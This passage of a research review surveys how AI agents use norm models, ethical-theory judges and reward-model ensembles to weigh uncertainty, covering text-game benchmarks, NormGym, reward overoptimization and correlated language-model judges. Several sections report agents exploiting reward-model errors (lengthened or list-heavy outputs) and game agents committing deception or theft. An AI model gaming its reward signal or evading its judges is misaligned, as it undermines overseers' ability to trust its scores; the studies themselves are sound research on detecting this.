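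The experiment didn't measure the norm model's uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that an agent should ignore it. The cut-off keeps only which side of 0.39 a score falls on, and a score of 0.45 could come from disagreement, a lack of relevant data, or the scene being missing from the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues ran one norm model and treated its output as noise to be reduced. They didn't test an agent that acted differently when the model was uncertain.

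The comparison also favours the cut-off, because the researchers fitted its value of 0.39 to labels from the test games but didn't recalibrate the raw score on the same labels or try a weight other than 10. Recalibrating with histogram binning, for example, might have given the two harmless commands the same low score. The result shows that an uncalibrated score makes a poor penalty when it is multiplied by a large number, but it doesn't show how a calibrated probability would have done.

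With the same ban and perfect labels from an oracle, immorality fell from 1.90 to 0.13, which suggests that the norm model's mistakes caused almost all of the remaining immorality. With the reward deduction, immorality fell only to 1.26 even with perfect labels, because that agent has to do something wrong before it can learn from the penalty, and a reward can outweigh the penalty.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a model trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is. It was worse than the everyday norm model at spotting immoral commands, and overall immorality was higher, at 2.44. But it did better on the gravest acts, such as murder, scoring 0.040 against 0.054. Two norm models that make different mistakes can be more useful together than alone, which is the argument for using an ensemble. The researchers suggest combining the two models but didn't test it.

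### Two other ways to use the score

Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, trained their norm model on *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. They tested their agents in three small text worlds. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery and can get information quickly by beating up an informant, or more slowly by doing him a favour. As in Jiminy Cricket, using the norm model to re-rank the agent's actions worked better than adding the model's output to the reward.

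This norm model returns two unbounded numbers, one for "normative" and one for "non-normative". Ordinary classifier training mostly shapes the difference between them, so their size is a poor guide to how familiar an action is. In principle, two such numbers could record the amount of evidence as well as its direction, like the vote counts in a beta distribution. Because wording can change a verdict, Nahian and colleagues had online workers describe each action and kept three descriptions of it, so that the researchers' own phrasing wouldn't bias the results. These descriptions also come closer to providing a measure of doubt, since a verdict that differs between them is fragile.

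GALAD, an agent for the Jiminy Cricket games, uses the norm score before it starts to play. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on transcripts of other games to propose commands. Delphi estimated the probability that each command in the transcripts was bad in its scene, and the training weighted each example in proportion to 1 − P(bad). An example with a probability of 0.32 counts for 68% of its normal weight, and one with a probability of 0.95 for only 5%. The small model learns to propose fewer harmful commands, so Delphi, which is about 100 times larger, doesn't have to run during the game. GALAD did 25% less harm than earlier norm-guided agents and scored 4% better at the games.

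GALAD keeps the whole probability, so an uncertain judgment has a smaller effect than a confident one. But it treats a 0.5 that comes from disagreement the same as one that comes from ignorance. The score is also available only during training, so an agent that meets an unfamiliar scene during play has nothing to consult and no sign that it should slow down or ask.

In the same paper, Ammanabrolu and colleagues found that people often disagree with the labels used in these games, which is a problem for every result on them. Five online workers judged each of 210 labelled scenes after seeing the 15 turns before it. They agreed with the original labels on whether an act was good or bad in only 67% of cases, and matched the full label, including its degree and who was affected, in 24%. Two annotators had agreed on the broad category of all 42 scenes they both labelled, which made the original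 labels seem very reliable. But both followed the same written scheme, which judges an act without regard to what led up to it. Breaking into a house is bad under that scheme whatever the reason. An agent that shared the workers' views would therefore contradict the labels in about a third of these scenes. The researchers responded by counting only whether an act was good or bad, and not the degree.

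### Five judges and a fallback action

In a more recent experiment, Overman and Bayati adjusted the agent's caution while it played MACHIAVELLI, a collection of choose-your-own-adventure games in which the player picks one of about five options at each step. The benchmark distinguishes 13 kinds of violation, including deception, stealing and spying. They used language models for three jobs in the experiment.

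Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game and rated the usefulness of each option from 0 to 10. In separate calls, it counted how many of the 13 kinds of violation each option involved. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each judged one concern: harm, honesty, respect for other people's autonomy, fairness or trust. They rated each option from 0 to 10, with higher ratings for better behaviour.

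The games have no option to do nothing, so the fallback action was whichever option had the lowest violation count, with ties broken at random. An option's penalty adds up how far each judge's rating of it differs from the same judge's rating of the fallback:

penalty(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(fallback)| + … + |q₅(a) − q₅(fallback)|

The agent chose the option that maximised usefulness − caution × penalty. Caution started at 0, and the conformal update rule adjusted it after every step, with a step size of 0.1. The loss was the number of violations beyond the minimum available, so the agent wasn't penalised for violations it couldn't avoid. Each setting had ten 100-step runs in each of two games.

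| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Always fallback | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250 |

The violation rate ended up near the target in both games, but the effect on reward differed a lot. With the loosest target, 15%, violations in *Hero of Kendrickstone* fell by about two fifths and the reward stayed the same. In *Pendragon Rising*, even this target reduced the agent's reward by a fifth. All ten unchecked runs of *Pendragon Rising* had exactly the same result, so the comparison there is effectively based on a single playthrough.

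A stricter target led to more caution. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, peak caution averaged 0.49 with the 15% target and 0.82 with the 5% target. With the 5% target, the agent earned 39.5 points, only slightly more than the 35.0 it would have earned by always taking the fallback action. Rewards varied so much between runs that this difference may be due to chance.

### What it means that the rates matched the targets

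These results are weaker evidence about the quality of the five judges than they seem. Under the update rule, the total loss differs from its target only by the change in caution divided by the step size. With 100 steps and a step size of 0.1, each 0.1 of caution at the end of the run therefore corresponds to a difference of one percentage point between the violation rate and the target. The 6.2% violation rate for the 5% target corresponds to a final caution of 0.12. This relationship holds even if the judges' ratings are poor. If the ratings were random numbers, caution would still rise after each violation until the agent took the fallback action often enough to keep the violation rate near the target.

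Good judges should increase the reward, because they let the agent keep useful options that are harmless. The study did not measure their contribution in the games, which would require running the same targets with random or shuffled ratings and comparing the rewards. By the same calculation, the final caution for the 15% target in *Hero of Kendrickstone* would be −0.23. Unless the researchers stopped caution from falling below zero, as they did in their coding test, the agent was by then receiving a bonus for moving away from the fallback action.

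In the experiment, Sonnet's violation counts define the loss and also determine the fallback action. The fallback is the option with the fewest violations, so its loss is always zero. The guarantee requires a harmless fallback, which the researchers got by definition, but a developer can't do that in an office. The 0.0% in the last row also follows from the definition, and means that the agent committed no avoidable violation by Sonnet's count.

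Any violation that Sonnet doesn't count is missing from the loss, the choice of fallback and the results. If Sonnet didn't count reading a rival's letters as spying, the agent could read any number of them and still meet any target. Sonnet also plays the game, so it may well miss the same violations when playing as when counting. Comparing Sonnet's counts with people's judgments of the same options would show how large this problem is. A smaller problem is that the proof assumes a loss between 0 and 1, while in the experiment an option can exceed the minimum by several violations.

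The penalty is also flawed, because it counts every difference from the fallback, including improvements. In an invented example, the player meets an injured traveller. Neither walking past nor helping involves a violation, and the random tie-break has made walking past the fallback.

| Option | Usefulness | Harm | Honesty | Autonomy | Fairness | Trust | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
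| Walk past | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Help him | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Rob him | 8 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

No judge rates helping below walking past, yet helping has a penalty of 10. The agent prefers helping to walking past only if caution is below 0.10, and to robbing only if caution is above 0.33, so it doesn't help at any level of caution. It robs the traveller until caution reaches about 0.19, and walks past him after that. If the penalty counted only ratings below the fallback's, helping would have no penalty and the agent would help at any caution above 0.125. The absolute differences come from an older method for avoiding side effects, where they reduce an agent's incentive to manipulate its surroundings, but with norm judgments they also penalise actions for being rated above the fallback.

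Finally, the penalty adds up the judges' concerns and doesn't measure how much they disagree. Suppose all five judges rate one option 2 points below the fallback, while a single judge rates another option 10 points below it and the other four see no difference. Both options have a penalty of 10, but a penalty on the variance of the ratings or a worst-case rule would treat them very differently. Even the second case isn't really a disagreement, because the judges rate different things. The honesty judge may give a lie a low rating while the harm judge rates it harmless, and both can be right. Doubt about honesty would show only if several judges rated honesty. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can adjust an agent's caution to meet a target for a measured loss, but it doesn't test whether an agent behaves better when it takes its judges' uncertainty into account.

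### Agents that are unsure which ethical theory is right

Some researchers give an agent several ethical theories instead of several norm models. The agent is then uncertain about which theory to follow, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. One theory might rank actions by their consequences, while another might forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. Combining them is difficult because they have no common scale. For example, if one theory counts lives saved and another counts broken duties, neither provides a way to weigh a life against a duty.

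In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) had an agent choose each action by a vote among moral theories, weighting each theory by how likely the agent considered it to be correct. They tested two voting systems on simple grid versions of the trolley problem, in which the agent can sacrifice one person to save several. Splitting belief between theories curbed some of the extreme behaviour that came from following a single one. The researchers wrote the theories by hand as reward functions, so the agents did not have to allow for errors in a learned norm model.

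Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, replaced the handwritten theories with a language model. GPT-4o-mini takes the role of a follower of each of five ethical traditions in turn, dividing a total belief of 1 among the available actions each time. The traditions are consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. A formula from sensor engineering then merges the five sets of beliefs. It gives less weight to a set that conflicts with the others, adjusts for how spread out the beliefs in each set are, and combines the results using a rule from Dempster-Shafer theory. The merged belief in an action becomes the agent's reward for taking it, and a further term keeps the agent close to what it had learned about its task.

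In one test, a robot has to cross an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk, with eleven babies in the way. Passing a crying baby soothes it, and passing a sleeping one wakes it. The agent came close to perfect behaviour, although a handwritten reward for soothing and waking babies worked better. When the agent failed, the cause was often GPT-4o-mini's spatial reasoning rather than its moral judgment. The model would output that a sleeping baby lay to the right and that waking it was wrong, then choose to move right because the milk was in that direction.

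The result depended on how the researchers asked the model for a judgment. When they told it to act as a moral agent, without naming any theory, the robot woke more sleeping babies and soothed fewer crying ones. Developers who prompt a chat model for a norm score therefore risk changing the agent's behaviour when they change the role they assign to the model.

This way of merging beliefs has two drawbacks for an agent that needs to know how unsure it is. The Dempster-Shafer rule multiplies the beliefs in each action and rescales them. If all five theories give one of two actions a belief of 0.6, the merged belief is 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 0.88. This increase is reasonable when five independent sensors report the same fault, but here one language model produced all five beliefs, so the merged belief rises without any new evidence. The rule also reduces the influence of a theory that disagrees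 with the rest. That suits a factory, where a sensor that contradicts the others is probably broken, but a dissenting ethical theory may be the only one that takes account of the people who get hurt. After the merging, the agent receives a single number, as it would from an ordinary norm model.

### Stated confidence in a newly inferred norm

The agents described so far began with a norm model or an ethical theory, but an agent may also have to work out unwritten local rules, as a newcomer to an office does. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by placing an agent among six to ten characters in a small simulated community, such as a café. Everyone is subject to one hidden rule, and a red cross appears over anyone who breaks it. The 50 rules are arbitrary so that a model can't know them from its training. One forbids moving on three turns in a row, and another requires everyone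 to leave by the left-hand door.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. At every step it writes down its best guess and a confidence between 0 and 1. The last guess and its confidence then go into the prompt for a series of test episodes. In these episodes, the agent must complete two errands without breaking the rule, although the shortest route always breaks it.

| Agent | Both errands done, no violation |
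|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% |

These figures are for the layout in which the agents had learned the rule. In new layouts, Opus 5 still scored 51.3%. The human figure covers 25 of the rules and uses the best result for each, so it shows that people can do the task but not how well they do it on average.

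The confidence values would be the obvious signal for deciding when to be careful, but nobody knows yet whether they match accuracy. An agent that writes 0.9 might be right 90% of the time or half the time. Li and colleagues don't report a comparison of confidence with accuracy, but the data for one exist, because they had another model grade the accuracy of all 70,000 guesses.

Two observations suggest that the models will be overconfident in their guesses. The stronger models' guesses improved over the first 50 steps or so and then hardly changed, although many were still wrong and the agents kept breaking the rule. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody may move within six cells of a member of another group. It watched other characters make 173 such moves without receiving a red cross, and gave up the belief only when it received a cross itself. Every violation in NormGym gets a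 cross, so one unpunished move disproves this guess. Even an observer who suspected that some crosses were missing should have dropped it long before the 173rd move.

The models typically learned most from their own violations, less from those of others, and almost nothing from watching people behave correctly. Training a small model on related exercises raised its success from 0% to 13.7% on rules it hadn't trained on, but it still hardly learned from others' behaviour. An office assistant with this weakness would learn what offends people mainly by doing it.

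A single confidence value is also a poor fit for what the models believed. Opus 5's final guesses often contained four or more rules. Of all the rules it stated, 43% had no basis in the hidden norm and 29% only repeated the instructions. In one case, it correctly worked out how people queued at the counter but added two restrictions that didn't exist. The agent may have good reason to be sure of the queue rule and none to be sure of the others, so a separate confidence for each rule would show which ones to check.

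Penalizing violations can make a simpler type of agent complete far fewer tasks with little improvement in compliance. The researchers trained neural networks from scratch by trial and error. With no penalties, one of them completed all its errands on the familiar layout, but did so without a violation only 6.7% of the time. They then deducted 20 points for a violation and 5 for a collision, compared with a reward of 10 for each errand. Its score for completed errands fell from 100% to 10.7%, and success without a violation rose only to 8.0%. The agent spent more than half its time standing still because it had learned that acting was risky, but not which actions to avoid.

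NormGym covers only some of the uncertainty an agent would face in an office. Its characters all follow the same rule and punish violations immediately and in public, so they never disagree about the rule or silently resent a violation. The newcomer can only move or wait, so it can't ask anyone what the rule is. Being told the rule more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate, so one truthful answer from another character would have helped it more than the 200 steps of watching.

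## Experiments with ensembles of reward models

None of the game experiments tested whether an agent behaves better when it accounts for how much several norm models disagree about an action. Researchers have run that test on reward models, which score how much people would like an AI system's output. To train one, a developer shows people two responses to the same request, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the model until preferred responses tend to score higher. The scores can then steer a language model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the system delivers the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model to write higher-scoring responses.

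Like a norm model, a reward model is trained on human verdicts, outputs one number and makes mistakes. But its training fixes only the differences between the rewards for responses to the same request, so no particular reward separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. The verdicts are mostly about what would help the person who asked, and rarely about third parties such as the owner of a mailbox. Reward models are also subject to more optimization. Searching thousands of responses for the highest reward tends to find ones that the model overrates, while an office assistant may be choosing among ten actions.

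### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose three norm models score opening the mailbox at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70, and the agent blocks any action with a combined score above 0.5.

| Rule | Calculation | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.70) / 3 | 0.32 | permits |
| Worst case | highest of the three | 0.70 | blocks |
| Variance penalty | 0.32 + 3 × 0.074 | 0.54 | blocks |

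The variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, is 0.074 here. The developer chooses the weight on the variance, and with a weight below about 2.5 the agent would open the mailbox.

The signs are reversed for reward models, because a high reward is good and a high norm score is bad. A pessimistic estimate of reward is therefore the lowest reward in the ensemble, or the mean minus the variance. If a developer reused code that takes the lowest score for a norm model, the system would use the score of the most permissive of the three models.

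The worst-case rule, which also appeared in planning over world-models, becomes stricter as an ensemble grows. If each norm model wrongly flags 5% of acceptable actions and their mistakes are independent, an ensemble of five models flags 23% of acceptable actions and an ensemble of 32 flags 81%. The three rules, like the worst-case guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, do not respond to disagreement among people if all the models predict the same disagreement.

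### Five members that differ only in their random seed

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules on language models. Overoptimization means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Measuring true quality with people would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. This model labelled the better response in each pair, and they trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often human annotators disagree. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.

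The researchers selected the best of up to 12,500 responses. A common measure of how far choosing the best of n responses moves a system from its ordinary output is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 8.4 for 12,500 responses but only 1.4 for an assistant that picks one of ten actions.

With correct labels, all three rules improved final quality by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With flipped labels, the improvement reached about 75%, but the mean rule overoptimized, while the worst-case rule and the variance penalty did not. Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where both pessimistic rules reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. Without an ensemble, the drift penalty had to be 20 times larger, which lowered quality. Ensembles of four reward models usually did about as well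 as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

These results favour ensembles partly because of the experiment's design. The label flips were random, so they didn't push every member towards the same mistake. Disagreement about norms is often systematic, for instance when one group of colleagues consistently objects to something that another group accepts. And because the study used a reward model in place of people, it couldn't detect mistakes that this model shared with the ensemble.

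### Mistakes that every member makes

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human preferences and made their ensembles more varied. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, using a different random seed and therefore a different sample of web text each time. They then trained five reward models per task from each pretrained model. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one.

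On test pairs similar to the training data, reward models of the same size were about equally accurate. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

One task was to summarize Reddit posts. An ensemble of the largest reward models, each from a separate pretraining run, picked the summary with the highest mean score. A still larger reward model preferred that summary to the original model's in 90% of cases, compared with 87.3% when the ensemble's members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% when a single reward model picked the summary. Using the mean score was usually the best rule or close to it, and using the lowest score did worse than the other rules. That differs from the earlier study's result with flipped labels, perhaps in part because the responses here were chosen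 from at most 64 candidates.

Reinforcement learning exposed mistakes that the ensembles did not prevent.

| What the reward models judged | How the outputs changed |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness in conversation | The share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50% |
| Quality of summaries | Length doubled, and so did the longest sequence of characters shared with the original post |
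| Factual accuracy of summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

Every member gave these outputs high rewards, so the spread between members could not be used to detect the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members differ near the boundary between good and bad responses but extrapolate in the same way far from their training data. Norm models could have the same weakness. If all of them had learned from stories in which considerate people use polite words, an agent trained on their scores could learn to describe its actions politely. "I kindly check my colleague's mailbox" might then get five similarly low scores.

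The study also notes that two reward models can have identical preferences even if one gives every response to a request 3 points more than the other. The lowest reward then always comes from the same model and gives no information about uncertainty. The researchers avoided this by training each model to keep its rewards for a pair of responses centred on zero. Norm scores share a scale from 0 to 1, but one norm model may still be consistently harsher than the others, and the worst-case rule would then always use its score. Calibrating each model separately against human verdicts reduces this problem.

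An agent could use disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble to decide when to ask a person, but an early result is discouraging. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving (2022) trained an ensemble of reward models on resampled data and used its uncertainty to choose which examples people should label. This worked no better than choosing at random, and the uncertainty was only weakly related to the models' errors. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the models all being built from the same language model.

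### Measuring unfamiliarity with a single model

Keeping five large models in memory is expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from one reward model instead. Just before its final step, the model represents each request and response as a list of numbers, e. The uncertainty of its reward is proportional to

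u = √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = λI + the sum of e eᵀ over all training examples

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. For example, if each example consists of two numbers, λ = 1 and all 99 training examples are at (1, 0), then M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new example at (1, 0) gets u = √(1/100) = 0.1, while one at (0, 1), a direction absent from the training data, gets u = 1.

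M contains no labels, so u doesn't depend on how people voted, which could be useful for norms. Posting a birthday reminder would get a low u if the training data contained many similar cases, even if people disagreed about them. Giving another company's AI agent access to a calendar would get a high u. But like the similarity check of Plaut and colleagues, the estimate works only if the model's representations of an action with permission and the same action without it are clearly different.

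In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, this estimate rose as the reward drifted from the reward given by a larger reference model. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the drift less well, and using five didn't solve the problem. The researchers then used each estimate to penalize uncertain rewards during training. In evaluations that combined human raters with GPT-4, the single-model version won 39.5% of comparisons on a conversation dataset and lost 31%. On the Reddit summaries, it won 64% and lost 26%. Part of this advantage may come from its larger reward model.

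*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four inexpensive methods:

- several small output networks on top of one language model
- several sets of lightweight added weights, called LoRA adapters
- dropout, which switches off random parts of one model and measures how its output changes
- a Bayesian output layer with a formula close to the one above

The Bayesian layer scored best in most settings. The size of the language model and whether it had already learned to judge preferences mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The comparison measured the quality of the estimates, so it doesn't show which method would best guide a system's behaviour. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a study of behaviour in which LoRA ensembles were harder to exploit than several output layers on a shared model.

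### Pessimism about each action or about the whole

Zhang and colleagues also prove that penalizing each response for its own uncertainty is more conservative than using the single worst plausible reward model for all responses together. Suppose two norm models judge two actions that an assistant will take on the same day.

| | Open the mailbox | Message the owner | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
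| Model A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Worst case for each action | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 |

Neither model predicts more than 0.80 violations in total, but taking the worst case for each action separately gives 1.30, because it uses Model A for one action and Model B for the other. With a cut-off of 0.5, this rule blocks both actions. An agent that considers one model at a time has more actions available, but it loses protection against the case where each model is too lenient about one of the actions.

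*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that conservative training on fixed data, which is meant to keep a model close to a trusted reference, can make the model exploit reward errors more when it later continues to learn from its own outputs. Conservative training is a different technique from a worst-case rule, but this result is a reason to test pessimistic norm-guided agents again after any further training.

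### Why adding members soon stops helping

Let s² be the variance of one member's error and r the correlation between the errors of any two members. The error of the mean of n members then has a variance of

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the members' errors are independent (r = 0), averaging five members reduces the variance to a fifth. With r = 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of its original value. Since 1/0.68 = 1.47, the five members reduce the variance about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. Adding more members could not raise this figure above 1/0.6 = 1.67.

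The same formula applies to models that predict everyday norms. Strimling and colleagues tested four such models, with error correlations of 0.29 to 0.60. Together they would be equivalent to between 1.4 and 2.1 independent models, depending on the average correlation.

Variance also does not measure bias, the error that the members make on average. Suppose half the people in an office would object to an action, but norm models trained the same way return 0.20 on average. Adding more of these models brings the ensemble's mean closer to 0.20, with less spread to suggest a problem.

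In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study systems trained on the mean of n reward models, assuming that the models are independent draws from one source, such as repeated training runs. They prove that as n grows, a system's true reward approaches what it would have received by optimizing the source's average reward model. The average gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves it. The system approaches the ideal if that average model is correct, but if the model is biased, the system approaches the result of optimizing the bias.

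The theorem offers little assurance about small ensembles under strong optimization pressure. The gap is multiplied by a constant that can grow exponentially as the penalty for drifting from the original model weakens. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the proof's upper limit on that constant is about 5 billion. The theorem also covers only the mean, not a worst-case rule, which can still work when most members are wrong, as long as one of them gives the bad output a low score.

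### How often language model judges fail together

Developers increasingly prompt several chat models to judge an output and count their votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent such judges are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

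All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A worst-case rule fails on these pairs because no member objects. An agent that asked a person whenever the judges disagreed wouldn't have been safe either. It would have asked about 681 of the 1,000 pairs and acted alone on the other 319, where the unanimous verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike.

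In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had frontier and open models choose the better of two responses in 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety. The frontier models were three versions of Gemini, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The open models were much smaller.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
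|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| All 6 frontier models | 68% | 0.41 | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| 6 frontier and 5 open models | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

Together, the votes of GPT, Claude and Grok are worth little more than one judge's, even though the models come from three companies. Their majority vote was right less often than the average single model, though differences of a few points on 300 pairs could be due to chance.

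Some of the correlation may come from the labels. Suppose each judge independently finds the better response 89% of the time, but in 20% of the pairs the recorded label is wrong or reflects only one side of a disagreement. Each judge would then appear to be 73% accurate, and the judges' errors would correlate at 0.5. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random barely changed the correlation, but with weaker judges and a different dataset. On contested norms, models marked wrong on the same pair may all be choosing the response preferred by people whose views the label left out. Because the models agree, an agent would still get no warning that the person affected might object.

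Models also tend to make the same mistakes in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), which compared models with international surveys, several models had large errors on the same moral topics, including political violence, suicide and stealing property. They did better on divorce and drinking alcohol.

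### What variety adds and what it costs

Changing only the random seed adds little to an ensemble. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their seed, and the second added the equivalent of just 0.11 of an independent judge. Using judges from different companies or model families doesn't guarantee independent errors either. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel fell from the equivalent of 2.2 independent judges to 1.9, because the strongest judges failed on the same items.

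Mixing strong and weak models makes the errors in an ensemble less correlated. On a general benchmark, the errors of frontier and open models had a correlation of only 0.07. But weaker judges add mistakes of their own. On the same benchmark, the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group of eleven models.

A developer can use labelled cases to look for a better combination of judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. This increased the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They removed judges that were among the six most accurate and added judges that ranked 15th or lower. One of the four datasets consisted of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, so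 the method isn't limited to abstract language tasks. Labelled cases are also enough to calculate what a panel is worth, and in Kohli's data the figure settled after about 200 items.

An ensemble can also include judges with different ethical perspectives, but, as in the MACHIAVELLI experiment, a gap between them doesn't measure uncertainty about any one concern. These perspectives can help with disagreement among people if they are based on evidence about those people, such as the values Russo and colleagues drew from people's own reasons. For an office, a developer could train one norm model on managers' verdicts and another on staff verdicts. Wide disagreement between the models would indicate whom to consult, but close agreement wouldn't show that either model was correct.

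The computation an ensemble needs depends on how its members are made to differ. Five separate norm models scoring ten possible actions need 50 evaluations for each decision, which is cheap with small classifiers but slow and expensive with frontier chat models. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch, but most developers can't afford to do this at the size of current chat models. Small output layers on one shared model add little computation, but they all miss whatever that model misses.

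The obvious alternative to polling models is to ask people. Li and colleagues' study of 32 judges also compared the panel's votes with the verdicts of many people on three language tasks. The panel's estimate of how people's opinions were split was about as accurate as one from a random sample of two to four people. The study extrapolated that even an unlimited number of similar judges would do no better than four people. If the same held for office norms, asking four randomly chosen colleagues would tell a developer at least as much about the split as polling every available model.

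## Experiments on agents that ask people for help

Asking a person helps only if an agent does it at the right moments. Robotics researchers have tested this with robots that stop mid-task to ask for help, and more recent studies with language models that can hand a decision over to a human.

### From a list of options to a question

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a system for robots that get their next steps from a language model. Suppose someone tells the robot to place "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds an option E, "an option not listed here". The model then has to choose the correct letter, and the probability it gives each letter is treated as its confidence in that option. Using letters avoids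 comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length.

Conformal calibration on 400 labelled examples sets a confidence cut-off, and every option that reaches it goes into the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot shows the person the options in the set and asks them to pick one. If none is right, the person stops the robot. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrated on whole tasks, using the model's lowest confidence in any correct step of each task.

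The researchers ran the system on real robots with PaLM 2, a Google language model. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which appeared in its instructions. A mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them in drawers or threw them away. The researchers compared the system with an uncalibrated method that added options in order of confidence until their total confidence reached a fixed level. They tuned that level so that the method gave the same share of correct plans as the system.

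| Task | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Uncalibrated | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Uncalibrated | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans, but its task completion rate in the kitchen was lower than the target because the guarantee covers the choice of a step, not whether the robot can carry it out. It also interrupted people often, asking at least one question in 92% of the food-sorting trials. With GPT-3.5, which is biased towards options D and E, plans for the kitchen tasks were still correct 87% of the time, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases. The weaker model therefore took up more of people's time but did not make the robot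 less reliable.

Ren and colleagues also tried an ensemble of 20 differently worded prompts in simulation. It did well at moderate success rates but took 20 times as much computation. In some scenarios, none of the 20 prompts led the model to the correct option, so that option had zero probability and never appeared in the question.

### Fewer needless questions

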